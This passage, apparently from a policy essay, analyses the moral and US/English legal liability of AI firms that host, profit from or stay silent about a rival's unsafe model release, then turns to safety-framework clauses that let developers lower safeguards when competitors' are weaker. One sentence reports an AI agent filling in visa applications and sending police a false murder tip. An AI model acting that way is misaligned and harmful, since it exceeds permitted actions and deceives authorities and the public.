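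Kutz's example of the guard fits Birch fairly well, since Birch also keeps quiet on purpose. But a guard who lets a burglar in usually wants him to succeed, while Birch wants Alder to be disgraced. It is hard to say Birch is doing its part in a shared project with Alder, so it seems to lack a participatory intention. Kutz's later description, of a state of mind directed at both one's own conduct and the wrongdoer's, fits Birch better, because Birch's plan works only if Alder keeps selling the flawed model until the scandal breaks.

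Birch is complicit most clearly on Lepora and Goodin's account. It chose to stay silent, although it knew about the danger and knew that a report might end it. That makes it complicit even if it later turns out that Alder would have done nothing. Birch's silence was necessary for the danger to continue in 25% of the possible cases. With R at 1 and B still at 10, its blame is 2.5, compared with 4 for Cedar.

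The formula would also give Birch 2.5 if it had kept quiet only to save the $200,000, because it doesn't share Alder's purposes in either case. But waiting for the scandal seems worse, since it gives Birch a reason to hope that the danger lasts. Goodin and Pasternak's argument explains the difference. Birch planned to profit from Alder's wrong and acted on that plan by withholding the report, which is a wrong in addition to its complicity.

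Birch could have hired the same sales staff without doing anything wrong if it had first reported the flaw to Alder, and then to a public authority when Alder ignored it. It would have been preparing for a scandal it had tried to prevent, and it could still have kept the $60 million. Reporting would have put that money at risk, because Alder might have fixed the flaw quietly, but the risk of missing out on a gain is a poor excuse for leaving the public in danger.

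Birch can also change its mind on any day before someone uses the flaw. Reporting the flaw in the third month would end its contribution, but Birch would still be responsible for the first two months. If an attacker used the flaw during those two months, Birch could no longer claim that it owed the victims nothing or that its debt was limited to $60 million. Alder would be first in line to pay, and Birch and Cedar would be next.

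## Legal liability for assisting another firm's wrong

Lepora and Goodin would call Cedar complicit because it knowingly contributed to Alder's release. A US court would require more than that to make Cedar pay the victims. The victims' most obvious claim would be for aiding and abetting, the legal form of complicity, and the Supreme Court has read that doctrine narrowly since 2023.

### Halberstam v. Welch

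In Halberstam v. Welch (1983), a federal appeals court in Washington held Linda Hamilton liable for the death of Michael Halberstam, whom her partner, Bernard Welch, killed while burgling his home. Hamilton wasn't there and may not have known about the killing. The couple had lived together for five years and had become rich, although Welch had no job. He went out most evenings and came back with antiques, jewellery and precious metals, some of which he melted into ingots in the garage. Hamilton kept the books, had his customers write their cheques to her, and falsified her tax returns when he told her to.

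The court drew three requirements from earlier cases:

1. The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
2. The defendant was generally aware, at the time, of playing a role in illegal or wrongful activity.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

The court also listed six factors for deciding whether help was substantial: the nature of the wrongful act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. Hamilton was never present, but a thief needs a way to turn stolen goods into money, and she provided one for every burglary. She knew Welch was committing some kind of property crime, and violence is a foreseeable risk of burglary, so the court held her liable for the killing as well.

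People who assist a wrong can owe damages for much more harm than they intended. Someone who helps others break into a building at night may have to pay for the whole building if the others light torches to see by and accidentally burn it down. By the same reasoning, a host that aided an unsafe release could be liable for a resulting epidemic, even though it never wanted one.

### Twitter v. Taamneh

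On 1 January 2017, a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter. A US statute allows victims of terrorism to sue anyone who aids and abets an attack, and Congress had named Halberstam as the framework for such cases. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit members and raise money. It also alleged that their algorithms had recommended ISIS videos to people likely to watch them, and that the companies had earned advertising revenue from the videos and done too little to take them down.

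In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided and abetted an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub. The Court accepted that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they were playing some role in its activities. But Justice Thomas wrote for the Court that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and the wrong in this case was the nightclub attack, not everything ISIS did. The plaintiffs did not allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the attack, or that the gunman had ever used them.

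Thomas treated knowledge and assistance as parts of a single test, in which strong evidence of one can make up for weak evidence of the other. If the help was direct and extraordinary, a court can more easily infer that the defendant meant to take part. If the help was slight or remote, the plaintiff needs better evidence of intent. The family had no strong evidence of either direct, extraordinary help or intent.

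Offering the same service to everyone helped the companies' case. ISIS had uploaded its videos as any other user could, and the algorithms matched all kinds of content with whoever was likely to watch it. Thomas compared the platforms to a mobile phone company, which doesn't aid and abet a drug deal just because the dealers arranged it by phone. He allowed for exceptions where a company provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells goods so dangerous that supplying them to a terrorist group could amount to aiding a foreseeable attack. His example was a drug distributor in a 1943 case that had mailed far more morphine than normal to an illicit operation.

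The rest of the complaint was about the companies' failure to act. Thomas wrote that the law doesn't usually treat inaction as assistance, since otherwise anyone who watched a robbery without calling the police would be aiding and abetting it. The family's case might have been stronger if another rule had required the companies to remove ISIS's posts. Even then, he thought, such distant inaction would not have counted as knowing and substantial help with the attack.

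The plaintiffs also alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS. This claim failed because they didn't say how much, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted that it could have been as little as $50. A larger payment might have counted as assistance. The money the companies earned from the videos did not, because aiding and abetting depends on the help a defendant gives. Some statutes, however, separately punish knowingly benefiting from a wrong.

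An article in Lawfare argued that the Court had effectively rewritten the statute by applying a new standard when Congress had asked for Halberstam. Justice Jackson joined the opinion but stressed that it was narrow, warning that the common-law principles it relied on might not apply in other contexts. Her warning matters for AI because most personal injury claims arise under state law, and state courts don't have to follow the Supreme Court's reading of a federal terrorism statute.

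### Smith & Wesson and the gun dealers

In June 2025, the Supreme Court took the same approach in Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos. Mexico had sued American gun makers, alleging that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling guns illegally to traffickers for Mexican drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes others commit with their guns. It makes an exception for a company that knowingly breaks the laws on gun sales, and Mexico argued that the makers had done so by aiding and abetting the dealers.

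The justices unanimously held that Mexico's complaint didn't support this. It hadn't identified particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted, and the makers mostly sold to independent distributors, not to the dealers. The Court regarded the makers' failure to police the dealers more strictly as indifference, which isn't participation in a crime.

### Whether Cox and Cisco narrow liability further

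Cox Communications, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, knew more about its customers' wrongdoing than Twitter did. Over about two years, a company working for Sony and other music copyright owners sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but in that time it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for copyright infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

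In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ended Cox's liability for its users' copyright infringement. Thomas, writing for seven justices, said that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no other significant use. Knowing about the infringement and continuing to provide the service isn't enough. According to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026), the majority seems to have rejected a test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough.

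Justice Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the new rule was too narrow. Under it, she wrote, a provider could connect a customer without liability even after he said his last provider had cut him off for years of piracy. She would have kept aiding and abetting as a separate route to liability. Aiding and abetting also requires intent, but she said courts can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the other person will shoot somebody, can count as intending to help even if he would rather the shooting didn't happen.

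Cox changes copyright law but leaves the more flexible test from the Twitter case in place elsewhere. The majority relied on the wording of the Copyright Act and on earlier copyright decisions. Even so, the law firm Knobbe Martens, in *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*, sees potential implications for generative AI services. Companies in other fields will probably also cite the ruling when accused of serving customers they knew were doing wrong.

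The allegations against Cisco, which makes networking equipment, were much more serious. Followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government persecutes, alleged that Cisco had designed a surveillance system to identify them and had promised to tailor it to the government's crackdown. They said officials had used the system to find and torture thousands of people. If these allegations are true, Cisco did more than offer an ordinary service available to any customer.

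The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) did not decide whether the alleged conduct would count as assistance. The plaintiffs had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring some claims for violations of international law in US courts. Six justices held that courts can't create new kinds of claim under it. Eight agreed that a separate statute on torture doesn't cover people who aid and abet, because it allows suits only against someone who "subjects" another person to torture. *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, concludes that the ruling has largely ended such suits against companies.

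Cisco therefore limits which laws let victims sue those who assisted a wrong, but it doesn't change what counts as assistance. If Congress ever allowed people to sue developers over unsafe releases, victims could probably use the new law against Alder but not against Cedar, unless it also mentioned aiding and abetting.

### Suppliers in war crimes trials

International criminal law has sometimes treated knowledge as enough for liability. In 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied the pesticide Zyklon B to concentration camps. The prosecution had to prove that people in the camps had used it to kill Allied nationals, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that he knew how it was being used, but not that he wanted anyone to die. The court convicted Tesch and his deputy, even though Zyklon B was an ordinary product with a legal use.

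The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later took a similar view, requiring that the help have a substantial effect on the crime and that the helper know the help would assist it. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court is closer to American law, since it requires the helper to act for the purpose of making the crime easier.

These tribunals wouldn't try Cedar, because an unsafe software release isn't a war crime. But the Tesch case addresses the worry that a knowledge standard would make every merchant liable for what every customer does. Tesch knew what a particular buyer was doing with his product, while Twitter knew only that some of its roughly 330 million users supported ISIS.

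### Whether Alder broke the law

Halberstam's first requirement is a wrongful act that causes an injury. In the 999 cases out of 1,000 in which nobody misuses Alder's model, nobody has been injured, so Cedar has not aided a wrong. If there is an epidemic, the victims would still have to show that Alder's release was a legal wrong. US law has no tort of releasing an unsafe AI model, so they would have to rely on an older tort, probably negligence or product liability.

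In Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove that the developer was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model. That is difficult while the industry is still working out what reasonable care involves. A jury could easily find a developer careless for skipping a biological misuse test that most labs run, but if hardly any labs run it, the developer can argue that it met the industry's standard.

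Proving what went wrong inside a model may be less of a problem. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining its data. A case over an epidemic would be harder to prove, because the victims would have to show that the attacker had used Alder's model and needed its help.

American courts had settled little of this by autumn 2026. OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress and a public nuisance. More than a dozen state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests they might investigate under existing consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. A Senate bill would have required online platforms to take reasonable care over features that keep children engaged, but the House passed a version without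 that requirement. The European Union was further ahead, with a directive due to take effect in December that makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

Strict liability was also winning support, which Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, links to a series of incidents. In one, an Anthropic agent tried to fill in US visa applications and sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the governments involved only months later, and the White House then ordered the leading labs to disclose all such incidents. Kahn cautions that strict liability might not work and could hold back open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' lines of business.

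Under strict liability, the victims could win against Alder without proving that it was careless, but they would still have to show that Cedar culpably took part.

### Applying the tests to Cedar and Birch

If a court found Alder negligent, the victims could accuse Cedar of assisting either the attack with the pathogen or Alder's release. The attack is the more obvious crime, but Cedar never dealt with the attacker and is about as remote from the attack as Twitter was from the nightclub attack. The claim about the release is stronger under Halberstam's six factors.

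| Factor | Twitter and the nightclub attack | Cedar and Alder's release |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | A mass shooting | Releasing an untested model without a safeguard |
| Amount of help | The same platform that everyone could use | The computers that ran the model |
| Presence | None | Ran the model while Alder sold it |
| Relationship | The same as with any other user | Business partner with 20% of the revenue |
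| State of mind | Knew that ISIS used the platform but didn't want to help it | Knew that Alder had skipped tests and wanted the model to sell |
| Duration | Several years | As long as it hosted the model |

Cedar will say that it rents computers to thousands of customers and treated Alder like the rest. That defence is strongest if Alder used Cedar's standard service on standard terms, and weaker if Cedar's engineers prepared servers specially for the launch. The revenue share also weakens it, because it makes the relationship look less like Twitter's with ISIS.

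Cedar's state of mind is the bigger problem for the victims' claim. Cedar knew about the skipped tests, but it didn't want Alder to skip them, and it may not have known that the model was dangerous. Sotomayor's way of inferring intent wouldn't help much, because it requires near-certainty about the consequences, and the chance of an epidemic was 1 in 1,000. Cedar could be certain that the release would expose the public to risk, but negligence law mostly requires an actual injury.

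A claim that Cedar aided and abetted the release would therefore probably fail, although a state court could reasonably disagree. The claim would be much more likely to succeed if Cedar had urged Alder to skip the tests to meet a launch date, because encouragement counts as assistance under all the American tests, including the strict one in Cox.

The victims could also try to avoid the doctrine by suing Cedar for its own negligence, which wouldn't require them to prove that Cedar meant to help Alder. Lior thinks that companies that host models may deserve a share of the liability when their own choices contribute to harm. But the victims would have to persuade a court that a host owes a duty of care to strangers whom a customer's product might injure, despite the general rule that nobody has to protect people from dangers that others create.

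Vicarious liability is another possible basis for a claim. In copyright law, a company can be vicariously liable if it profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. An appeals court rejected this claim against Cox because Cox had no direct financial benefit from its subscribers' piracy, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case. Cedar did profit directly from every sale of Alder's model. But outside copyright, vicarious liability mainly applies to employers and others who control the wrongdoer, and Cedar's only control was its ability to stop hosting the model.

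Birch is much less likely to be held liable than Cedar. It gave Alder no help, so a claim against it would fail regardless of what it knew or earned, even if it found the flaw in Alder's model and kept quiet while it waited for the scandal. Lepora and Goodin's account makes Birch complicit in that case, but a US court would probably compare it to someone who watches a robbery without calling the police. Dogwood could face a greater risk of liability if it encouraged Alder to leave the safeguards out of its next model, because words alone can be substantial assistance. The Halberstam court gave the example of a bystander who shouts "Kill him!" during an assault.

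### How far liability should extend

Thomas's main argument for a narrow rule is that a broad one would make ordinary merchants liable for whatever their customers did. A cloud company can't investigate thousands of customers, so it would drop any who were accused of wrongdoing, including many innocent ones. Small developers would probably suffer most, because a host loses little by turning them away. Tomaszewski, writing for a group that works on charities and security, notes that the Twitter ruling also gives some reassurance to aid and peacebuilding organisations in areas where terrorist groups operate.

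The argument for liability is that companies have little reason to prevent harm they will never have to pay for. Sotomayor pointed out that Cox is now free to abandon its system of warnings and suspensions. Cedar is in a similar position, because if it isn't liable, it keeps its $100 million whatever happens. If it were liable for the whole $100 billion and could pay it, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster would cost it $100 million on average, which is everything it earned from the model. It would have good reason to refuse to host the model until Alder ran the tests. Making only Alder liable has much less effect, because Alder could never pay for most of the damage.

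Thomas's worry applies mainly to companies that know only that some of their many customers are doing wrong. Cedar knew about a specific failure by a partner whose revenue it shared, and it could have asked for the tests before it agreed to host the model. A rule that made hosts liable only in those circumstances would not affect phone companies and internet providers.

But such a rule would give Cedar a reason not to ask what tests Alder had run. Lawmakers could deal with this by requiring hosts to ask. A host that didn't ask would then have broken its own duty, and its victims wouldn't need to prove that it had meant to help anyone else do wrong.

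## Legal liability for knowingly benefiting

Requiring hosts to ask about testing is one way to stop them from staying ignorant on purpose. Another is to hold companies liable for what they should have known, as Congress did for human trafficking. A company that profits from taking part in a venture that uses forced labour or sex trafficking can owe the victims damages if it should have known about the crimes, whether or not it asked.

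A claim for aiding and abetting depends on the help a company gave. A claim under the trafficking statute also requires that the company benefited, so it comes closer than most US law to a duty based on benefiting from a wrong. But the benefit is never enough on its own, and courts disagree about what else victims must prove.

### The trafficking statute

Section 1595, the U.S. Code's *Civil remedy* (2023) for trafficking victims, at first allowed them to sue only the traffickers. Since 2008 they have also been able to sue those who benefit, if they can prove four things:

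1. A venture broke the trafficking laws.
2. The defendant participated in the venture.
3. The defendant knowingly benefited from participating.
4. The defendant knew about the violation or should have known.

Courts have made the third requirement easy to meet. In *G.G. v. Salesforce.com, Inc*, Judge Hamilton (2023) wrote that a defendant only has to be aware that it is benefiting in some way. Salesforce had wanted a stricter rule, from a case about the film producer Harvey Weinstein, that the wrongdoer must have provided the benefit in return for help with his crimes. Hamilton found nothing in the statute to support that rule. *Franchise Frontlines* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Buchalter, describes a trial judge's ruling that even room rent can count as a benefit.

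Under § 1595, a defendant's gain helps determine whether victims can sue it but doesn't limit what it owes. Victims can recover damages for their injuries as well as attorneys' fees, so a motel that earned $60 from a room could owe someone millions. Goodin and Barry's innocent beneficiary, by contrast, gives up only what he gained.

### When doing business counts as participating

Most disputes are about participation. In one case, four victims of sex trafficking sued three hotel franchisors, including Wyndham and Choice, over crimes at two hotels in the Atlanta area. The victims alleged that hotel employees had acted as lookouts for the traffickers. The franchisors licensed their brands to the hotels and took a percentage of room revenue, including from the rooms the traffickers used. They also sent inspectors, who allegedly would have seen the trafficking.

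In *Doe #1 v. Red Roof Inns, Inc* (Judge Brasher, 2021), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the hotel franchisors. The court defined participating in a venture as taking part in "a common undertaking or enterprise involving risk and ...". The franchisors may have made money from the traffickers' room rentals, but they hadn't joined in the trafficking, and "observing something is not the same as participating in it". The victims argued on appeal that the venture was the hotel business, but the court refused to consider this because their complaints had described only "sex trafficking ventures".

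Salesforce, which sells business software, was much closer to the wrongdoer. In 2016 a trafficker advertised G.G., a 13-year-old runaway, on Backpage, a website that earned more than 99% of its revenue from adult advertisements. According to G.G.'s complaint, Salesforce had worked for Backpage since 2013. It supplied custom software, met Backpage's managers at least five times to assess their needs, and helped Backpage copy its systems so that it could move abroad before the government seized it.

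Hamilton's court, the Seventh Circuit, assumed these allegations were true and let the case go ahead. In his view, the venture could be Backpage's ordinary business of growing and making money, as long as that business had broken the trafficking laws. A "continuous business relationship" in which Salesforce supported Backpage was enough to suggest participation. Routine sales of standard products, such as furniture, telephones and pizza, would not count. Goldman (2026), in *Salesforce Still Can’t Avoid Tertiary Liability FOSTA Claims*, reports that Salesforce again failed to get the case dismissed when it returned to the trial court. He thinks the Seventh Circuit's ruling was flawed.

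The third case concerned cobalt, a metal used in rechargeable batteries. Sixteen people had been injured or killed while mining it in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, most of them as children. One had carried bags of rock for 10 to 15 cents a trip, until he fell nearly 20 feet into a tunnel and was paralysed. The miners or their representatives sued Apple, Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla, which bought cobalt from companies whose subsidiaries ran the mines.

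Judge Rao (2024), in *Doe 1 v. Apple Inc*, held for the D.C. Circuit that the miners could sue for damages but that their claim failed. She reasoned that buying an unspecified amount of cobalt through a global supply chain isn't participation in a venture. The technology companies owned no part of their suppliers and didn't share their profits and risks. The miners also argued that such large customers could have forced the mines to change. Rao replied that the only control the miners had identified was the right to stop buying, as Courthouse News reported.

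Eight Malians sued seven cocoa importers, including Nestlé and Hershey, saying traffickers had forced them to work on farms in Côte d'Ivoire as children. The importers bought nearly 70% of the country's cocoa, so the plaintiffs argued that each of them had more likely than not harvested cocoa for at least one of the seven. Judge Walker (2025), in *Coubaly v. Cargill Incorporated*, rejected this argument because market share doesn't show which farm supplied which company. The plaintiffs had to link the importers to the farms where the plaintiffs had worked, though they didn't have to trace particular beans.

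The Eleventh Circuit said more about its test in *A.G. v. Northbrook Industries, Inc.*, decided by March 2026. Two 17-year-old girls sued a motel where traffickers had sold them for sex. The court held that renting a room to a trafficker isn't participation, even if the motel knows about the trafficking. Victims need "something more", such as evidence that the motel gave the trafficker personal support. The traffickers spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to the staff. When the girls were locked out, an employee let them back into the room at a trafficker's request by phone, although they had no identification and weren't on the reservation. The court thought a jury could find that these facts were enough.

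The three appeals courts agree that an ordinary sale is not participation. They disagree about whether a seller participates by having a long relationship with a customer that it knows, or should know, is breaking the law. Hamilton's opinion suggests that such a relationship may be enough if the seller supports the customer's business. The Eleventh Circuit requires evidence that the two companies shared profits and legal risks, and it criticised a Colorado judge for accepting less. In June 2025, that judge had allowed some claims against American companies over stadiums in Qatar to proceed, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Allows Claims of Forced Labor to Build World Cup Stadiums*.

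### What a company should have known

Courts distinguish several kinds of knowledge of a wrong. Suppose Alder's safety report reveals that Alder didn't test its model for biological misuse. If Cedar reads the report, it has actual knowledge. If Cedar's managers suspect that tests are missing and tell their staff not to open the report, they are wilfully blind. If nobody at Cedar thinks to look, but a careful host would have, Cedar has constructive knowledge.

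US courts generally treat wilful blindness as equivalent to actual knowledge. In Global-Tech v. SEB, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is very probably true and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy.

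Under § 1595, victims can establish constructive knowledge by showing only that someone using reasonable care would have known of the violation. A related criminal provision of the U.S. Code, *Benefitting financially from peonage, slavery, and trafficking in persons*, requires knowledge or reckless disregard of the violation. Congress therefore made it easier to win damages from a careless beneficiary than to convict one.

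G.G. had a strong case on this point. According to her complaint, law enforcement and every state governor had publicly called Backpage a notorious trafficking site by 2008, and Salesforce's hometown newspaper published at least 400 articles about it between 2009 and 2017. Salesforce replied that it couldn't have known about G.G. herself. Hamilton answered that, by this reasoning, a builder could put up a better brothel and escape liability by never meeting the women inside. The Eleventh Circuit now agrees that a defendant doesn't need to know about the specific victim.

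General suspicion about an industry isn't enough for liability. In a case that Hamilton discussed, a New York court refused to hold a franchisor liable merely because it knew that trafficking happens in cheap hotels. Doing so would have confused "should have known" with "might have been able to guess". Likewise, a host that knows AI developers sometimes skip tests doesn't thereby know, or have reason to know, that Alder skipped them.

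### Cedar and Birch under a similar rule

Section 1595 covers only trafficking, forced labour and related crimes. No statute appears to make companies liable for knowingly benefiting from unsafe AI releases, but Congress could copy § 1595 and make the release of a model without legally required safeguards the underlying violation.

Cedar would easily meet two of the requirements, because it received $100 million and knew that Alder had skipped tests. It would be harder to decide whether Cedar had participated. Its 20% share of Alder's revenue resembles the franchisors' share of room revenue, which didn't make them participants. In April 2026 a Florida court again dismissed a claim that Wyndham had accepted a franchisee's revenue and failed to stop trafficking at the hotel, according to Lathrop GPM's *Florida Federal Court Dismisses TVPRA Claim Against Hotel Franchisor*.

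But the franchisors dealt with the traffickers only through the hotels, whereas Cedar dealt directly with Alder and ran the unsafe model on its own machines. If Cedar's engineers prepared servers specially for the launch, that would resemble the tailored support Salesforce gave Backpage. Cedar would then risk liability under any of the courts' tests, because it shared in Alder's profits and would earn less if the model failed. If Cedar only provided its standard service, it would have a good chance of winning in the Eleventh Circuit and a worse one in the Seventh.

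In either case, the victims would have a better claim than one for aiding and abetting, because they wouldn't have to prove that Cedar meant to help Alder do wrong. They would still need evidence that the attacker had used Alder's model. If the attacker might have used any of several labs' models, Alder's market share wouldn't show which one it was, just as the importers' 70% share didn't identify the farms.

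Investors could also be at risk of liability. Microsoft won the cobalt case partly because it owned no interest in the mining companies, but it does own part of OpenAI and takes a share of its revenue. A shareholder without votes, such as Amazon at Anthropic, could still argue that it isn't participating because it only monitors its investment and collects returns.

Birch would owe nothing because, although it knowingly gained $60 million, it had no venture with Alder. This holds even if Birch kept quiet about the flaw while it waited for the scandal, because staying silent about someone else's business doesn't count as participating in it.

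### Unjust enrichment

The law of unjust enrichment can require people to return gains even if they did nothing wrong. If a bank mistakenly pays £1,000 into the wrong account, the account holder has to give it back. English courts ask whether the defendant gained something, whether the gain came at the claimant's expense, whether it was unjust, and whether the defendant has a defence.

Most claims against someone who profits from another person's wrong fail on the second question. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court considered a claim by investment trusts that had paid their managers for tax that wasn't due. The managers had passed some of the money on to the tax authority. The trusts couldn't recover it from the authority because they had transferred value only to their managers, even though the authority would never have had the money without the trusts.

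People injured by the pathogen have an even more remote connection to Cedar and Birch, because they paid nothing to either company or to Alder. The cobalt miners had a closer connection to the defendants' products, but the courts dismissed their unjust enrichment claim along with their other claims.

Courts sometimes order a wrongdoer to give up its profits even if the victim lost less. For example, a company that secretly uses a competitor's trade secret may have to hand over what it earned. This remedy applies only to a defendant's own wrong, so it wouldn't apply to Birch. It could apply to Cedar only if the law treated Cedar as a wrongdoer, and courts seldom order it for carelessness.

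A recipient can also defend itself by showing a change of position, meaning it spent the money in good faith and would be worse off if it had to return all of it. The leading English case involved a solicitor who stole from his firm's client account and gambled the money away at the Playboy Club in London. In 1991 the House of Lords ordered the club to repay the firm, but let it deduct the winnings it had paid him.

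If the victims did have a claim to Cedar's $100 million, and Cedar had innocently given $30 million of it to charity because it felt richer, Cedar might have to return only $70 million. But the defence requires good faith, so Cedar would struggle to use it, having known about the skipped tests from the start. Goodin and Barry's excuse for beneficiaries who have made plans around a gain works in much the same way.

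### Trust property and the proceeds of crime

English law has a stricter rule, called knowing receipt, for people who receive property that someone else held on trust. Suppose a pension fund's manager steals $5 million from the fund and gives it to Cedar. The fund can demand the money from Cedar if it can trace the money there and Cedar knew enough about the theft to make keeping it unconscionable. Cedar is then personally liable for the value it received, even if it has since spent the money.

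A claim for knowing receipt depends on the claimant's continuing right to the property. In a case that reached the UK Supreme Court in 2023, a Saudi businessman held shares worth about $318 million on trust for a company and transferred them to a bank to pay his own debts. Under Saudi law, the transfer ended the company's rights in the shares. The court therefore held that the bank wasn't liable, regardless of what it knew.

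Knowing receipt and most unjust enrichment claims therefore start with property that belonged to the claimant, or value the claimant transferred, and follow it to the defendant. A competitor's extra sales revenue usually can't be traced back to the claimant in this way. Birch's $60 million came from customers who were free to spend it as they liked, and a claim to Cedar's revenue share would fail for the same reason.

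Rules on the proceeds of crime also follow property, but they mostly allow the state to take it. In the UK, acquiring property while knowing or suspecting that it came from a crime can be an offence. US law has a similar offence for transactions of more than $10,000 in the proceeds of certain crimes, but it requires knowledge rather than just suspicion. These rules would matter to Cedar only if Alder's release were a crime that they cover. Even then, they wouldn't apply to Birch, which earned its money from lawful sales of its own model.

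### Whether AI law should have a similar rule

The best argument for copying § 1595 is that hosts would no longer gain an advantage by not asking about a model's tests. A host could protect itself only by checking those tests before it runs the model, which the public would want it to do anyway.

One objection is that such a rule would be too vague. Trafficking is a crime that other laws already define, and no respectable business does it. But careful developers can disagree about whether a release is unsafe. A company shouldn't have to pay damages because its partner made a reasonable judgement that later looked wrong. Lawmakers could avoid this vagueness by listing specific violations, such as skipping a test that the law requires or lying about its results.

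Defining participation would be harder. In 2021 Brasher described the trial courts as "all over the map" on the meaning of § 1595's terms, and appeals courts still disagree about participation. The Eleventh Circuit admitted that its demand for "something more" was "not very illuminating guidance". An AI statute shouldn't copy that phrase and leave judges to interpret it. It could name the activities it covers, such as hosting the model, selling access to it or adapting equipment for its release.

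Businesses also worry that liability would discourage ordinary trade. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the court in *Doe I v. Apple Inc* to reject liability for forced labour far up a supply chain, according to its page on the case. In a later order in the Seventh Circuit's *G.G. v. Salesforce.com, Inc* (2023), Judges Scudder and St. Eve agreed that G.G. had a claim but warned that Judge Hamilton's broad language about continuous business relationships could be applied to much more ordinary dealings.

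Their warning matters especially for AI because the damages could be so large. A host that earned $100 million from running a model but could owe $100 billion in damages would have even more reason to turn away small developers than under a broad aiding-and-abetting rule.

Limiting Cedar's liability to its $100 million gain would make the risk easier to plan for, but would remove most of the deterrent if Cedar had to pay only after a disaster. If the chance of having to pay were 1 in 1,000, Cedar would lose $100,000 on average. The law would work better if Cedar had to give up the money whenever it knowingly or carelessly took part in a violation, whether or not anyone was hurt. If nobody was hurt, no private victim could sue, but a state attorney general could. Section 1595 already lets attorneys general sue sex traffickers on behalf of their residents.

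Even then, Cedar might gamble on not being caught. If the authorities discovered half of all violations, Cedar would lose $50 million on average and keep the other $50 million, before subtracting its hosting costs. A penalty of twice the gain would remove the expected profit. The court would also have to choose a baseline for measuring the gain.

A narrow statute along these lines would be worth having. It would cover companies that host or sell a model, list the violations that count, and tie the penalty to the company's gain. It should keep the participation requirement, because without it Birch would be liable for accepting customers who were leaving a dangerous model.

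## Lowering safeguards because a rival's are weaker

Dogwood, like Birch, took no part in Alder's release, so a statute like that wouldn't make it pay for what Alder did. But Dogwood then removed the biological safeguard from its own model and saved $40 million. Dogwood says the removal put nobody in more danger, because anyone who wants help growing a pathogen can already get it from Alder.

Several real developers have written safety policies that would let them argue the same way.

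### The clauses in companies' policies

In a safety framework, a developer publicly states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Many frameworks look at marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, because total risk is much harder to estimate. The baseline might be the models available in 2023, or the company's own previous model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines companies that use their competitors' models as the baseline.

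They found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 did this, openly or by implication, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some were vague. Amazon's test was whether a model gave more help than other public research or tools, which might include other models. Under Meta's framework, a model was critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, that would exempt the second of two equally dangerous models.

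Anthropic's clause became broader over time. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that doing so would add only a little to the risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government to regulate.

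OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, has a similar clause. It applies when another developer builds or releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and can then reduce its own safeguards if it meets three conditions:

1. It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
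2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

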